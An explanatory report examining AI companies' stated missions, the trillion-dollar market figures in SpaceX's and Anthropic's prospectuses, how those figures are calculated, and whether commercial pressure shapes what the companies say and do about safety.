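# Trillion-dollar market claims by AI companies, and how commercial incentives shape their safety and mission statements

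## What AI companies say their goals are, and the claim that money shapes them

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Most say they exist to benefit humanity. Some also tell investors that their market is worth tens of trillions of dollars a year, and some of their leaders warn that the technology could end in catastrophe. Critics think the prospect of so much money changes how these companies handle danger and talk about it. The companies mostly answer that a developer without commercial success will have no say in how AI turns out.

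### The companies and their documents

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit arm in 2019. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, that arm became a public benefit corporation (PBC) in October 2025, and the nonprofit still controls it. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose.

Seven OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic, which makes Claude, in 2021. According to former employees interviewed in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), the founders left mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and a majority of its board can be elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic began selling shares to the public in November 2026.

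Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, set up Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025. Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than any person at almost everything. Elon Musk's xAI merged with the social network X, and Musk's rocket company SpaceX then bought the combined firm, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Readers now have to look for xAI's goal in SpaceX's documents.

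Several of these firms aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Companies define it differently, and OpenAI has published two definitions. Its Charter, a statement of principles from 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Its current About page, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, defines it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Only the Charter's definition refers to economic value. A system that met it could compete for a large part of the work employers now pay people to do, so building the AGI that OpenAI's mission describes and building the product with the enormous market are the same task.

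A mission statement is a company's short official account of its purpose, which may appear on a website, in a charter or in a legal filing. The most consequential filing is the prospectus, or S-1, which a company submits to the US securities regulator before it first sells shares to the public. In it, the company describes its business and often gives a figure for its total addressable market (TAM), which is the yearly revenue it would have if it won every possible customer, not the revenue it expects. The company also warns investors of things that could harm the business, in passages called risk factors.

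Investors can sue over a materially false statement in a prospectus, so companies write one more carefully than an About page. But including an ideal in a prospectus does not legally oblige a company to follow it. Google featured its motto "Don't Be Evil" prominently in its 2004 prospectus, but the words had no legal force, as ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) points out. Anthropic's purpose has a firmer legal basis. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) traces it to Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, the document that legally creates the company.

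### The current wording

Google DeepMind's *Finding humour in AI*, a page on its website, gives the company's mission in its official wording. Meta's closest thing to a mission for AI is an open letter by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, quoted in part in PPC Land's *Meta CEO unveils personal superintelligence vision for everyone*. The SpaceX wording comes from its prospectus, as reported in Lichtenberg's *SpaceX IPO targets $28.5 trillion total addressable market* (2026).

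| Company | Stated goal | Document and date | Safety in the goal? | Profit in the goal? | Benefit defined? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | About page of OpenAI, November 2026 | No | No | Not here; partly in its principles |
| Anthropic | "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" | Prospectus of Anthropic, 26 October 2026 | Only as "responsible" | No | No |
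| Google DeepMind | "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" | Website of Google DeepMind, undated | Only as "responsibly" | No | Not here; examples on its About page |
| Meta | "to bring personal superintelligence to everyone" | Open letter, 30 July 2025, via PPC Land | No | No | Left to each user |
| xAI (SpaceX) | "to make life multiplanetary, to understand the true nature of the universe" and to carry consciousness to the stars | Prospectus, 20 May 2026, via Lichtenberg | No | No | No |

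Not all Chinese developers write in this style. In early 2025 DeepSeek, the best known of them abroad, said on its X profile that it aimed to unravel the mystery of AGI with curiosity. It did not mention safety, profit or humanity there.

None of the five goals in the table contains the word "safety", but some of the companies mention safety in nearby text. OpenAI adds on the same page that it is building "safe and beneficial AGI". Google DeepMind describes its staff as building AI "safely and responsibly", and Anthropic calls itself "an AI safety and research company" in *Making AI systems you can rely on*. SpaceX has a separate aim for AI in its prospectus, as quoted in Open Magazine's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX Files for Historic IPO, Reveals Massive AI Spending*, of a "truth-seeking artificial intelligence that advances scientific discovery". A count of safety words therefore depends heavily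 on how much text is included, and anyone who compares an old mission with a new one has to compare the same kind of text.

None of the stated goals mentions profit, but this is weak evidence of anything, since a for-profit company doesn't need to state that it seeks profit. The companies do discuss money elsewhere. Anthropic tells investors on the cover of its prospectus that it must balance their "pecuniary interests" against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. OpenAI writes that under its new structure mission and commercial success "advance together". SpaceX claims in its filing to have found the largest addressable market in human history, $28.5 trillion, most of it in AI.

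The companies are vaguest about what the promised benefit consists of. The fullest attempt to describe it is *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), in which OpenAI's chief executive names five principles, including wide access to AI, freedom for users, and a "universal prosperity" in which everyone can have an excellent life. He also uses the prosperity principle to explain why OpenAI buys "huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small". The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* interprets the whole list as a rationale for the company's business moves, and notes that Altman leaves out one alternative to concentrated power, a market with many competing providers. Google DeepMind gives examples of the benefit, such as advancing science, transforming work, and improving billions of lives. Zuckerberg wants people to direct superintelligence "towards what they value in their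 own lives", which leaves customers to define the benefit themselves.

A benefit this loosely defined is compatible with almost any business plan. Zuckerberg published a longer letter in 2026. It was online by 14 August, the date on the copy that Grosser (2026) blacked out word by word in *The Future is for Everyone*. Daly, in the same work, objects that superintelligence for every person on Earth is a market just the right size to justify any amount of spending. That the goal fits the spending isn't evidence of motive, because someone who sincerely wanted everyone to have the technology would describe the same market. But it does mean that the wording of a mission can rarely settle whether a company has kept to it.

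### Three claims that people run together

The claim that money shapes what AI companies say and do combines three claims: that the companies expect revenue in the trillions, that this expectation affects their decisions, and that it affects what they say about safety and their mission. A person can accept any one of these and doubt the others.

A TAM figure is poor evidence of what a company expects to earn, because it is a ceiling and appears in a document meant to sell shares. Spending is better evidence, especially compute commitments, which are contracts to pay for computing capacity over future years. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion. The company's revenue in the first half of 2026 was a little over $16 billion, according to *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026). A company would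 not sign such contracts unless it expected very large sales, though those sales could still fall well short of the figures in a prospectus. Evidence against the claim would include internal forecasts far below the public numbers, or contracts that a company could leave cheaply.

Good evidence that the expectation affects decisions would be a choice that changes when the money at stake changes and little else does, such as a release moved forward after a rival's launch or a safeguard dropped after customers complain. Outsiders can look for such choices using frontier safety policies, which are companies' published rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before further training or release. They can compare these rules with what the company then did. The clearest admission so far is about OpenAI's corporate structure. In *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*, written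 in late 2024, OpenAI said that it needed more capital than it had imagined and that investors at this scale "need conventional equity". This shows that investors' requirements influenced OpenAI's structure, but not whether they influenced its safety testing.

If a company gave up revenue for a principle, that would be evidence against the claim that money shapes AI companies' stated goals. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* reports that Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, that the Pentagon blacklisted it, and that rivals accepted the terms it had rejected. The refusal looks costly, but a sceptic can reply that it also won goodwill from customers and staff, so a single case like this is hard to interpret unless the loss clearly exceeds anything the company could have hoped to gain.

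It is even harder to tell whether money shapes companies' statements, because it could push them in either direction. Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger of AI and its willingness to pay for safety in order to sound like a normal company. Other critics accuse it of "doom marketing", which Bloomberg Tax's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) explains as hyping products as so good that they are bad. If critics can treat both playing down danger and stressing it as commercial, no statement could count against the charge. The claim is testable only if it specifies an audience and a direction, for example that companies tell investors less about extinction than they tell legislators, or that they soften their warnings before a share sale. Another version of the charge is safetywashing, which means presenting ordinary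 product or capability work as progress on safety. One can check that by asking whether the company would have done the work anyway for the sake of the product.

The best evidence against the claim that money shapes a company's stated goals would be that it gives every audience the same message, or says things that hurt its own interests. Anthropic has done some of both. It warns investors that its models could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as the Associated Press notes, and in September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the industry should slow down. Neither example is conclusive. Lawyers like thorough risk factors because they make a company harder to sue. And on Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic will not slow down alone. A company loses much less from a pause that binds all its competitors than from pausing by itself.

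Grand market figures and grand missions would turn up in the same companies even if money influenced nothing. Someone who believes that AI will soon do most human work has reason to expect trillions in revenue, to worry about disaster and to write a mission about all of humanity. Finding such figures and missions together is therefore not enough to infer the other claims from the first, though it is the usual reason for doing so.

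The expectation also has to influence the people who make the decisions. Anthropic's founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders, so outside investors cannot simply outvote them. But the founders have a large financial stake too. The Associated Press estimated that each could own shares worth as much as $28 billion. Even proof that money had altered decisions would not settle whether it had shaped the companies' statements, because a company can rush out a model without changing its mission statement.

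### The two opening positions

Critics argue, without necessarily thinking that anyone is lying, that a company loses no money by following its mission while the careful choice is also the profitable one, and that the strength of its commitment shows only when the two conflict. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that the "real test" comes when public benefit "becomes costly". On this view, trillion-dollar expectations make each cautious choice more expensive, because a month's delay or a refused customer means more lost revenue in a larger market.

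Some go further and say the change has already happened. Axios describes the founding principles of OpenAI and Anthropic as giving way to an arms race for market share. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, told Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, that the companies' owners see short-term profits as the reason for the research, though he thinks the researchers mostly follow their curiosity. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the harshest claim, that Anthropic's real mission, judged by its documents and behaviour, is commercial and strategic. These are informed opinions, and Hinton has long experience of the industry, but none of them separates the effect of money from the effects of rivalry, ambition or honest changes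 of mind.

AI companies argue, roughly, that commercial success serves their mission. They say that others will build powerful AI whatever a cautious developer does, and that the developers with the best systems set the standards and influence governments. They add that staying among those developers takes more capital than donors will give, and that investors want a return. OpenAI makes the central claim in its Charter, where it argues that it must be at the cutting edge because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". Anthropic also argues that safety is good for business. It wants a "race to the top" in which developers compete to have the safest systems, and it says "the market agrees". A spokesperson told Nolan that the company had sought to show "that it's possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially".

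Amodei acknowledges that this arrangement carries some danger. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes an essay in which he ranks AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments. He concedes that this is awkward to say as the head of an AI company.

The weak point in the companies' case is that it can justify nearly anything that brings in revenue, since revenue brings influence, which is supposed to improve safety. The companies need to name a situation in which they would give up their lead. OpenAI once did so in its Charter, which commits it to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project that shares its values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. The Charter gives a typical trigger as a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI could lose most of its business by keeping that promise, so the promise is a far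 better test of the mission than any sentence about benefiting humanity.

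## The trillion-dollar market figures and how they are calculated

People often quote trillion-dollar AI figures side by side, but the figures measure at least four different things. Some are a year's revenue for a company or an industry. Some are the extra output that AI might add to the world economy, most of which would go to people who don't sell AI. Others are spending on chips and data centres, which is a cost to OpenAI and revenue to Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips. A few are present values, which express the gains of all future years as a single sum. For scale, the world produces about $120 trillion of goods and services a year (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*).

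### Who has given which figure

The largest numbers are present values. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell estimates what AGI would be worth if it gave everyone on Earth the living standard of a comfortable person in a rich country. World output would have to rise about tenfold, from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. To turn a permanent yearly gain into one sum, economists divide it by a discount rate, which reflects how much less people value money that comes later. At a rate of 5%, the extra $674 trillion a year is worth $674 trillion ÷ 0.05, or about $13,500 trillion ($13.5 quadrillion). Russell gives the figure to show how strong the incentive to build AGI is, and doesn't suggest that any company would collect it. His figure is about 450 times the $30 trillion market that journalists have reported for Anthropic. Adding up all future years accounts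 for a factor of 20, and the rest comes from assuming a world ten times as rich.

Sam Altman of OpenAI went further in May 2019, though he gave no number. He told TechCrunch's Connie Loizos in a public interview that if OpenAI built AGI it could "maybe capture the light cone of all future value in the universe". A light cone is the region that a signal sent from here could ever reach. Altman was defending the cap that OpenAI had just put on its investors' profits, and he went on to say that no one group of investors should have so much. Critics quote the remark as a boast.

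Consultancies and banks produced most forecasts of AI's effect on world output, including the best known. PwC estimated in 2017 that AI could add $15.7 trillion to the world economy in 2030, and McKinsey's estimate a year later was $13 trillion. Both firms were writing years before ChatGPT, about AI that mostly sorted, recommended and predicted. In 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could raise world output by 7%, or nearly $7 trillion, over ten years. These forecasts are now too old to use as estimates of what current models can do.

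Chip makers and their customers give figures for infrastructure spending. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told analysts in August 2025 that he saw an opportunity of $3 trillion to $4 trillion in AI infrastructure over the next five years. Altman told reporters that month to expect OpenAI to spend trillions on data centres. Spending on this scale is good for Nvidia's shareholders, but for an AI company's shareholders it is an expense that the company has to match with revenue.

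Some of the trillion-dollar figures describe revenue that companies might actually receive. Elon Musk told Tesla's investors in January 2025 that Optimus, the company's humanoid robot, could bring in more than $10 trillion in the long run. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that AI companies and chip makers could plausibly come to earn about $3 trillion a year. SpaceX's $28.5 trillion and Anthropic's $30 trillion or more are instead total addressable markets (TAMs), which are only upper limits on revenue.

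| Who | Figure | When, and to whom | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | $13,500 trillion | 2019, readers of his book | Present value of AGI |
| Altman | "all future value in the universe" | May 2019, public interview | Value of AGI for ever |
| PwC | $15.7 trillion | 2017, published report | Gain in world output in 2030 |
| McKinsey | $13 trillion | 2018, published report | Gain in world output by 2030 |
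| Goldman Sachs | Nearly $7 trillion | 2023, published report | Gain in world output over ten years |
| Huang | $3–4 trillion | August 2025, Nvidia's analysts | Infrastructure spending over five years |
| Musk | Over $10 trillion | January 2025, Tesla's investors | Revenue from robots |
| Amodei | About $3 trillion | January 2026, readers of his essay | Yearly revenue of AI and chip companies |
| SpaceX | $28.5 trillion | May 2026, prospectus | TAM |
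| Anthropic | Over $30 trillion, later $40 trillion | August and October 2026, press reports on its pitch to investors | TAM |

### SpaceX's $28.5 trillion, line by line

SpaceX's figure is only slightly smaller than the output of the United States, as Axios' *SpaceX's galaxy math* (2026) points out, even though it excludes China and Russia. It is also about 1,500 times the company's 2025 revenue, which Wang and Seetharaman of Reuters put at $18.7 billion. Most of that revenue came from Starlink, its satellite internet service, while the AI business lost $6.4 billion. Yet AI accounts for $26.5 trillion of the TAM, or 93%, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026).

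SpaceX doesn't publish the full calculation. Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX's $28,500,000,000,000 TAM*, a Substack analysis, tries to rebuild each line from the sources SpaceX cites. The last column below gives research firms' market forecasts as Cape Fear Advisors quoted them.

| Line in the prospectus | SpaceX's figure | Likely calculation | Forecasts for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | $370 billion | Estimate by Novaspace, a research firm | $700–800 billion for commercial space, 2030 |
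| Starlink broadband | $870 billion | 1.75 billion households × $42 a month | $440–470 billion for all fixed broadband, 2030 |
| Starlink mobile | $740 billion | 6.5 billion devices × $9.50 a month | $15–30 billion for satellite-to-phone service, 2030 |
| AI infrastructure | $2.4 trillion | Number of chips × hourly rent | $400–700 billion of yearly spending, 2030 |
| AI subscriptions | $760 billion | 5.5 billion people × $11.75 a month | $40–75 billion, 2030 |
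| Digital advertising | $600 billion | World spending on digital advertising, 2025 | Google and Meta took $420 billion in 2025 |
| Enterprise applications | $22.7 trillion | Size of the world's digital economy | $1.1–1.4 trillion for enterprise software, 2030 |

For several of these lines, SpaceX counts everyone who could conceivably buy and multiplies by a monthly price. For subscriptions, it counts every person over the age of ten outside China and Russia. The arithmetic is correct, and a TAM is supposed to be an upper limit, but the broadband figure is about twice what the industry's own forecasters expect all broadband companies to earn together. SpaceX also doesn't give a year for its total, which combines some inputs for 2025 or 2026 with others for 2030.

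Enterprise applications, meaning AI products for businesses, make up four-fifths of the total. Cape Fear Advisors traced this line item to a report by the Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO), an intergovernmental body that Saudi Arabia and five other countries founded in 2020. The DCO measures the world's digital economy, which it defines as activity that relies on digital technology or is enabled or greatly improved by it. This includes online shopping, card payments, streaming, telecoms and digital banking, and comes to about $22.7 trillion, or a fifth of world output.

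The wording of the prospectus only partly supports this. SpaceX lists the DCO's report among its 41 sources. But in the risk factor that explains its AI estimates, it names only the research institute RAND, projections of demand for computing, and its own assumptions, and doesn't connect the DCO to the enterprise line. The case therefore depends mainly on two numbers matching to three digits, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. However, SpaceX says it excludes China and Russia from its global estimates, and a measure of the world's digital economy would normally include both. Either SpaceX did not apply its exclusion to its largest line, or it reached the number some other way.

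If the DCO is the source, the total has two faults. SpaceX has counted telecoms, data centres and online advertising twice, because they are part of the digital economy and also have their own lines in the table. The larger fault is that most of the $22.7 trillion is not money anyone could spend on software. When a shop sells a pair of shoes online for $50, the measure includes the whole $50, but the shop would spend only a small part of it on AI. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University who specialises in valuing companies, calls a $22 trillion market for xAI "more hallucination than estimate" in *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!*, his August 2026 presentation on AI as a business.

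Cape Fear Advisors also objected that SpaceX describes no sales force or other organisation for selling to businesses on this scale, but Wang and Seetharaman found in the filing that SpaceX plans a specialised sales force and will send engineers to work inside customers' companies. These are still only plans, and Cape Fear Advisors put SpaceX's current revenue from enterprise applications at about zero.

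### How the AI-infrastructure figure depends on the price of a chip

The $2.4 trillion for AI infrastructure is easier to check, because it has a physical basis. Cape Fear Advisors reconstructed it as the rent that all the world's AI chips would earn in a year:

- Data centres worldwide will draw about 235 gigawatts of power by 2030, a projection that the analysis takes from RAND. If 70% of this goes to AI, AI has 164.5 gigawatts.
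- One Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, needs about 1.3 kilowatts, including cooling. Dividing 164.5 gigawatts by 1.3 kilowatts gives 126.5 million chips.
- A year has 8,760 hours. A chip that customers rent for 80% of them earns money for 7,008 hours.
- The median rent for an H100 in 2025 was $3.33 an hour, so each chip earns about $23,300 a year and all of them together earn about $2.95 trillion.

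That is 23% more than the $2.4 trillion SpaceX filed, so SpaceX must have used at least one different input. A rent of about $2.71 an hour would give SpaceX's figure, and so would chips that are busy 65% of the time instead of 80%. Cape Fear Advisors reasonably attributed the gap to "modest input adjustments". But the figure can't be very precise if such ordinary adjustments change it by more than half a trillion dollars.

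The hourly rent can vary more than any other input. It was about $8 in early 2023 and had fallen by more than half by the end of 2025. If the other inputs stay the same, each ten-cent change in the rent raises or lowers the market figure by about $89 billion.

| Hourly rent of one chip | Yearly market |
|---|---|
| $8.00 (early 2023) | $7.1 trillion |
| $3.33 (median for 2025) | $2.95 trillion |
| $2.71 (the rent that gives SpaceX's figure) | $2.4 trillion |
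| $1.75 (Cape Fear Advisors' assumption for 2030) | $1.55 trillion |
| $1.00 | $0.89 trillion |

Cape Fear Advisors mistakenly gave a market size of $1.24 trillion for a rent of $1.75, when its analysis's own inputs give $1.55 trillion. The published figure is close to the result of scaling down the $2.4 trillion in SpaceX's filing in proportion to the fall in rent.

But the table probably exaggerates how fast the market would shrink. By 2030 data centres will mostly hold newer chips, which do far more work per unit of power than an H100 and can rent for more. Cheaper computing also brings in customers who couldn't afford it before. Revenue depends on how much a gigawatt of data centre can earn in a year, and the rent of one ageing chip is a poor guide to that. Even so, if SpaceX applied a 2025 price to a 2030 quantity, as the reconstruction implies, it left out the fall in price that is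 the main effect of building so much capacity.

### Anthropic's figure, and what it counts

The figure of more than $30 trillion for Anthropic comes from an August 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report that cited unnamed people familiar with the company's plans, according to *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more* (Dina, 2026). Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October. Two days later, *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity* (Hindustan Times, 2026) gave the higher figure and tied it to the economic value of the work produced by knowledge workers, who deal mainly in information, such as lawyers, accountants and programmers. The date suggests that the $40 trillion figure comes from the prospectus and that $30 trillion was an early report of the same estimate, which later grew or which the *Journal*'s sources understated.

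Both numbers are far too large to be counts of software sales. The 191 technology companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of American shares, had revenue of $2.4 trillion last year, according to figures in Dina. Anthropic's TAM is more than twelve times that because the company counted the work AI models could do, rather than what businesses now spend on technology. Alex Brunicki, a venture capitalist, told Nolan that older software made workers more productive but rarely replaced them. If a model can do a job from start to finish, he said, its market is "essentially the labor market for that work output".

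Fred Hickey, who writes an investment newsletter, thought the $30 trillion absurd because the American economy produces only $32.5 trillion a year, but that comparison is unfair because the TAM covers the world. It is better to compare the figure with the world's total pay, which Amodei's essay puts at about $60 trillion a year. $30 trillion is half of that and $40 trillion is two-thirds, which seems too much for knowledge workers alone, even though they earn more than average. The figures make more sense if Anthropic counted the value of what knowledge workers produce, which is larger than their pay because it also covers their employers' profits and other costs.

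A company's revenue can be far smaller than such a total, as an example with hypothetical percentages shows. If workers are paid $30 trillion a year and AI can do 30% of the work, the pay for that work is $9 trillion. If AI companies charge 20% of the wages they replace, the market is worth $1.8 trillion, and a company with a quarter of it has $450 billion in annual revenue.

$30 trillion × 30% × 20% × 25% = $450 billion

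That would be one of the largest revenues any company has ever had, but it is 1.5% of the starting figure. The result depends heavily on how much of the work AI can do and what share of the wage sellers can charge. If AI can do 60% of the work and sellers can charge 40% of the wage, the same company earns $1.8 trillion. If sellers can charge only 5% and the other original assumptions hold, it earns about $113 billion.

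The full TAM requires all three percentages to be 100, which means that AI does all the work, one company has all the customers, and the AI costs as much as the wages it replaces. The first two assumptions are normal for an upper limit, but the third would leave most employers with no reason to switch, because they would save nothing. Even a monopoly with a perfect product could therefore not earn the full TAM from work that people already do. This makes a TAM based on wages harder to reach than one based on sales of an existing product, where customers have already shown that they will pay the price.

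Amodei reaches his $3 trillion in a similar way. In a note to his essay, he points out that $3 trillion is 5% of the world's pay, which a company could earn by charging 20% of what human workers cost and winning a quarter of the market. This assumes that AI can do all of the work. If it could do 30%, as in the example, the figure would be $900 billion. He adds that cheaper labour would almost certainly increase demand for it. A TAM based on wages can therefore be too low. For example, a small firm that could never afford a lawyer to read every contract might buy the service at a fifth of the price. Nobody is currently paid to do that work, so the $30 trillion doesn't include it.

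### Why most of the gain would go to customers

Suppose a firm pays someone $100,000 a year for a job that an AI system can do for $5,000 in computing costs. If only one company sells such a system, it can charge $90,000 and the firm still saves money. If a second company has a system about as good, it can offer $80,000 and take the customer. The two keep undercutting each other until the price just covers the cost of running and developing the system. The firm then keeps most of the $100,000, at least until its own rivals buy the same system and cut their prices, when the saving passes to the firm's customers. In the illustration above, buyers pay $1.8 trillion for AI to do $9 trillion of work, saving the other $7.2 trillion.

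Judging by economic history, sellers could keep even less. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the total value of their innovations in the second half of the twentieth century, with nearly all of the rest going to consumers. That is an average over the whole economy, and some firms kept far more, but it is much less than a TAM figure implies.

Whether AI companies will do better depends mostly on how hard their best models are to copy. Brunicki warned Nolan that Anthropic's share could come under pressure as businesses adopt models for their own industries, built on cheaper open-source systems. Damodaran expects basic AI tools to become cheap, with sellers competing on cost, while products for demanding work could keep high prices, especially once a customer has built them around its own data. If he is right, a company that wants a large share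 of the wages it replaces has to stay ahead of whatever its rivals give away or sell at cost, so the size of the TAM matters less to it than the length of its lead.

### Earlier claims, and economists' estimates

Uber is the standard comparison. When it sold shares to the public in 2019, it estimated its market at $5.7 trillion for rides alone, according to Wang and Seetharaman (others round this to $6 trillion). Nolan explains that Uber calculated this by valuing all the miles that people travel by private car and public transport. In 2024 its revenue from everything, including food delivery, was about $44 billion, less than 1% of that estimate. WeWork, which rents out office space, claimed a $3 trillion market when it tried to sell shares in 2019. It abandoned that sale and went bankrupt in 2023, but Uber became steadily profitable, so a very large TAM evidently doesn't show whether a business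 is good.

Economists have mostly estimated how much AI will add to output instead, and some of their estimates are very low. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu, who won the Nobel prize in economics that year, multiplied a string of fractions much as a TAM calculation does. He assumed that about 20% of tasks in the American economy are exposed to AI and estimated that firms would find it worthwhile to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. An average cost saving of about 14% on those tasks would raise productivity by 0.66% over the decade. In today's American economy, that is worth roughly $215 billion a year.

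Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied the same year in *AI and Growth*. They kept Acemoglu's method but used higher values for the fractions, based on their reading of the research. Their middle estimate was 0.68 percentage points of extra productivity growth per year, about ten times Acemoglu's, and their range ran from 0.07 to 1.24. The gap between the two estimates shows how uncertain the inputs were.

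Acemoglu's inputs are also out of date. He relied on experiments with models from 2023 or earlier, which helped people write and answer customers' questions but could not carry out a long task alone. By the end of July 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year, according to Bloomberg figures in Nolan, and its customers presumably expect to gain more than they pay. Revenue doesn't measure productivity, and some of this spending will be wasted. But sales this large, at one company of several, are hard to reconcile with a technology that firms find worth using for less than a twentieth of their tasks.

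Damodaran cites an estimate that AI investment provided about 1 percentage point of America's 2.5% growth in both 2024 and 2025. This is weak support for the large market figures because it includes the building of data centres, which would raise output for a while even if nobody ever used them.

The remaining disagreement is about whether AI will speed up research. Acemoglu's method covers cheaper ways to do existing tasks and largely sets aside the possibility that AI accelerates science, or its own development, within ten years. Amodei thinks sustained growth of 10–20% a year may be possible, mainly because he expects this acceleration. Anthropic has put this expectation at the centre of its business. Mowshowitz describes the core plan in its prospectus as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. If that works, Acemoglu's estimate will look far too low. Even then, a TAM of $40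 trillion would not necessarily be a good estimate of any company's revenue, because fast growth can occur alongside low prices.

### What a company is doing when it publishes a TAM

A TAM is part of a sales pitch. Chang (2026) reported in *Anthropic prepares IPO pitch centered on a $30 trillion AI market* that Anthropic would use its figure to argue for a high valuation and continued heavy spending on infrastructure. Bankers help build such figures, and investors expect them. Damodaran calls the TAM "a gaming tool in the hands of founders, venture capitalists and bankers". In its prospectus, SpaceX cautions readers not to give its market data "undue weight" and warns that its estimates may be wrong. A figure published on these terms is very weak evidence of what a company's leaders believe.

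Their other statements are better evidence of that. Amodei's $3 trillion figure appears in a passage warning about the concentration of wealth, and Altman made his remark about the light cone to explain why investors should not get everything. Neither man was trying to sell shares, though talk of enormous stakes can attract investors whatever its purpose. Amodei's figure is less than a tenth of the market his company reportedly describes to investors. He seems to expect an industry of historic size and to know that the TAM does not describe it.

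Anthropic's choice of method reveals more than the total. It based its market figure on the value of people's work, though business spending on software would also have given more than a trillion dollars. A company that uses this method is telling investors that its largest opportunity is to do work that employers now pay people for. It is hard to see how the same company could tell the public that it expects AI mainly to assist workers. Anthropic's mission doesn't rule the method out, since cheap expert work might benefit humanity a great deal, but the people who now do the work would bear much of the harm.

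Brunicki expects professional investors to treat the TAM as "a kind of mission statement", in Nolan's paraphrase, and to build their own models from contracts, products and revenue over the next five years or so. Smaller investors are more likely to take it literally. The professionals' approach produces much smaller figures. Anthropic reportedly aims for close to $200 billion in annual sales by the end of the decade, which is 0.5% of $40 trillion.

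A share price, unlike a total addressable market (TAM), implies a revenue target that the company can miss. Damodaran worked backwards from $2 trillion, the rumoured value of Anthropic before it sold shares. An investor who wants 10% a year needs that to grow to about $5.2 trillion in ten years. Damodaran calculates that, even if Anthropic keeps 30% of its revenue as profit after tax, it would then need yearly revenue of close to $1.2 trillion, or close to $2 trillion if the market takes fifteen years to mature. The $1.2 trillion is only 3% of a $40 trillion market, but it is about 18 times what Anthropic was earning in July 2026.

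## How investment, computing contracts and share ownership create pressure for revenue

People who bought Anthropic's shares in November 2026 paid mostly for revenue that the company had not yet earned. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) multiplied one quarter's revenue by four and valued the result at roughly 6.7 to 8.4 times annual sales, as the market then valued Meta and Alphabet. By this estimate, existing revenue accounted for only 31–38% of the $1.5 trillion valuation implied by Anthropic's offer price.

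Forecasts of very large sales lead to pressure for revenue. They attract capital, which the company spends on computing capacity that it has to reserve years ahead. These reservations fix its costs for those years, whatever it sells, so a release that comes three months late loses three months of revenue and saves almost nothing.

### From a forecast to a computing contract

In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. PitchBook (2026) calculated that this valuation required revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030, five to seven times Anthropic's yearly rate by the third quarter of 2026. The prospectus then gave investors a market figure of $40 trillion, which a method note equates with knowledge workers' wages. Revenue had risen by 47% in three months, but according to a Reuters report cited by Cape Fear Advisors, some investors at a meeting in October were disappointed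 that growth was slowing.

Much of the capital comes from firms that sell computing. According to the investor Inter Capital, Amazon promised Anthropic up to $25 billion in April 2026, of which $20 billion depends on milestones, and Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion from SoftBank, Nvidia and Amazon, and new computing deals with Nvidia and Amazon. Alongside its public share sale, Anthropic sold another $26.0 billion of shares to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom (Anthropic, 2026).

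A developer that stopped buying chips would hurt these investors as both sellers and shareholders. But they can't vote against such a decision at Anthropic, because the class of shares they bought carries almost no voting rights under the terms in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Their influence has to come through prices, chip supplies and, if Amazon's milestones are commercial ones, the next instalment of funding.

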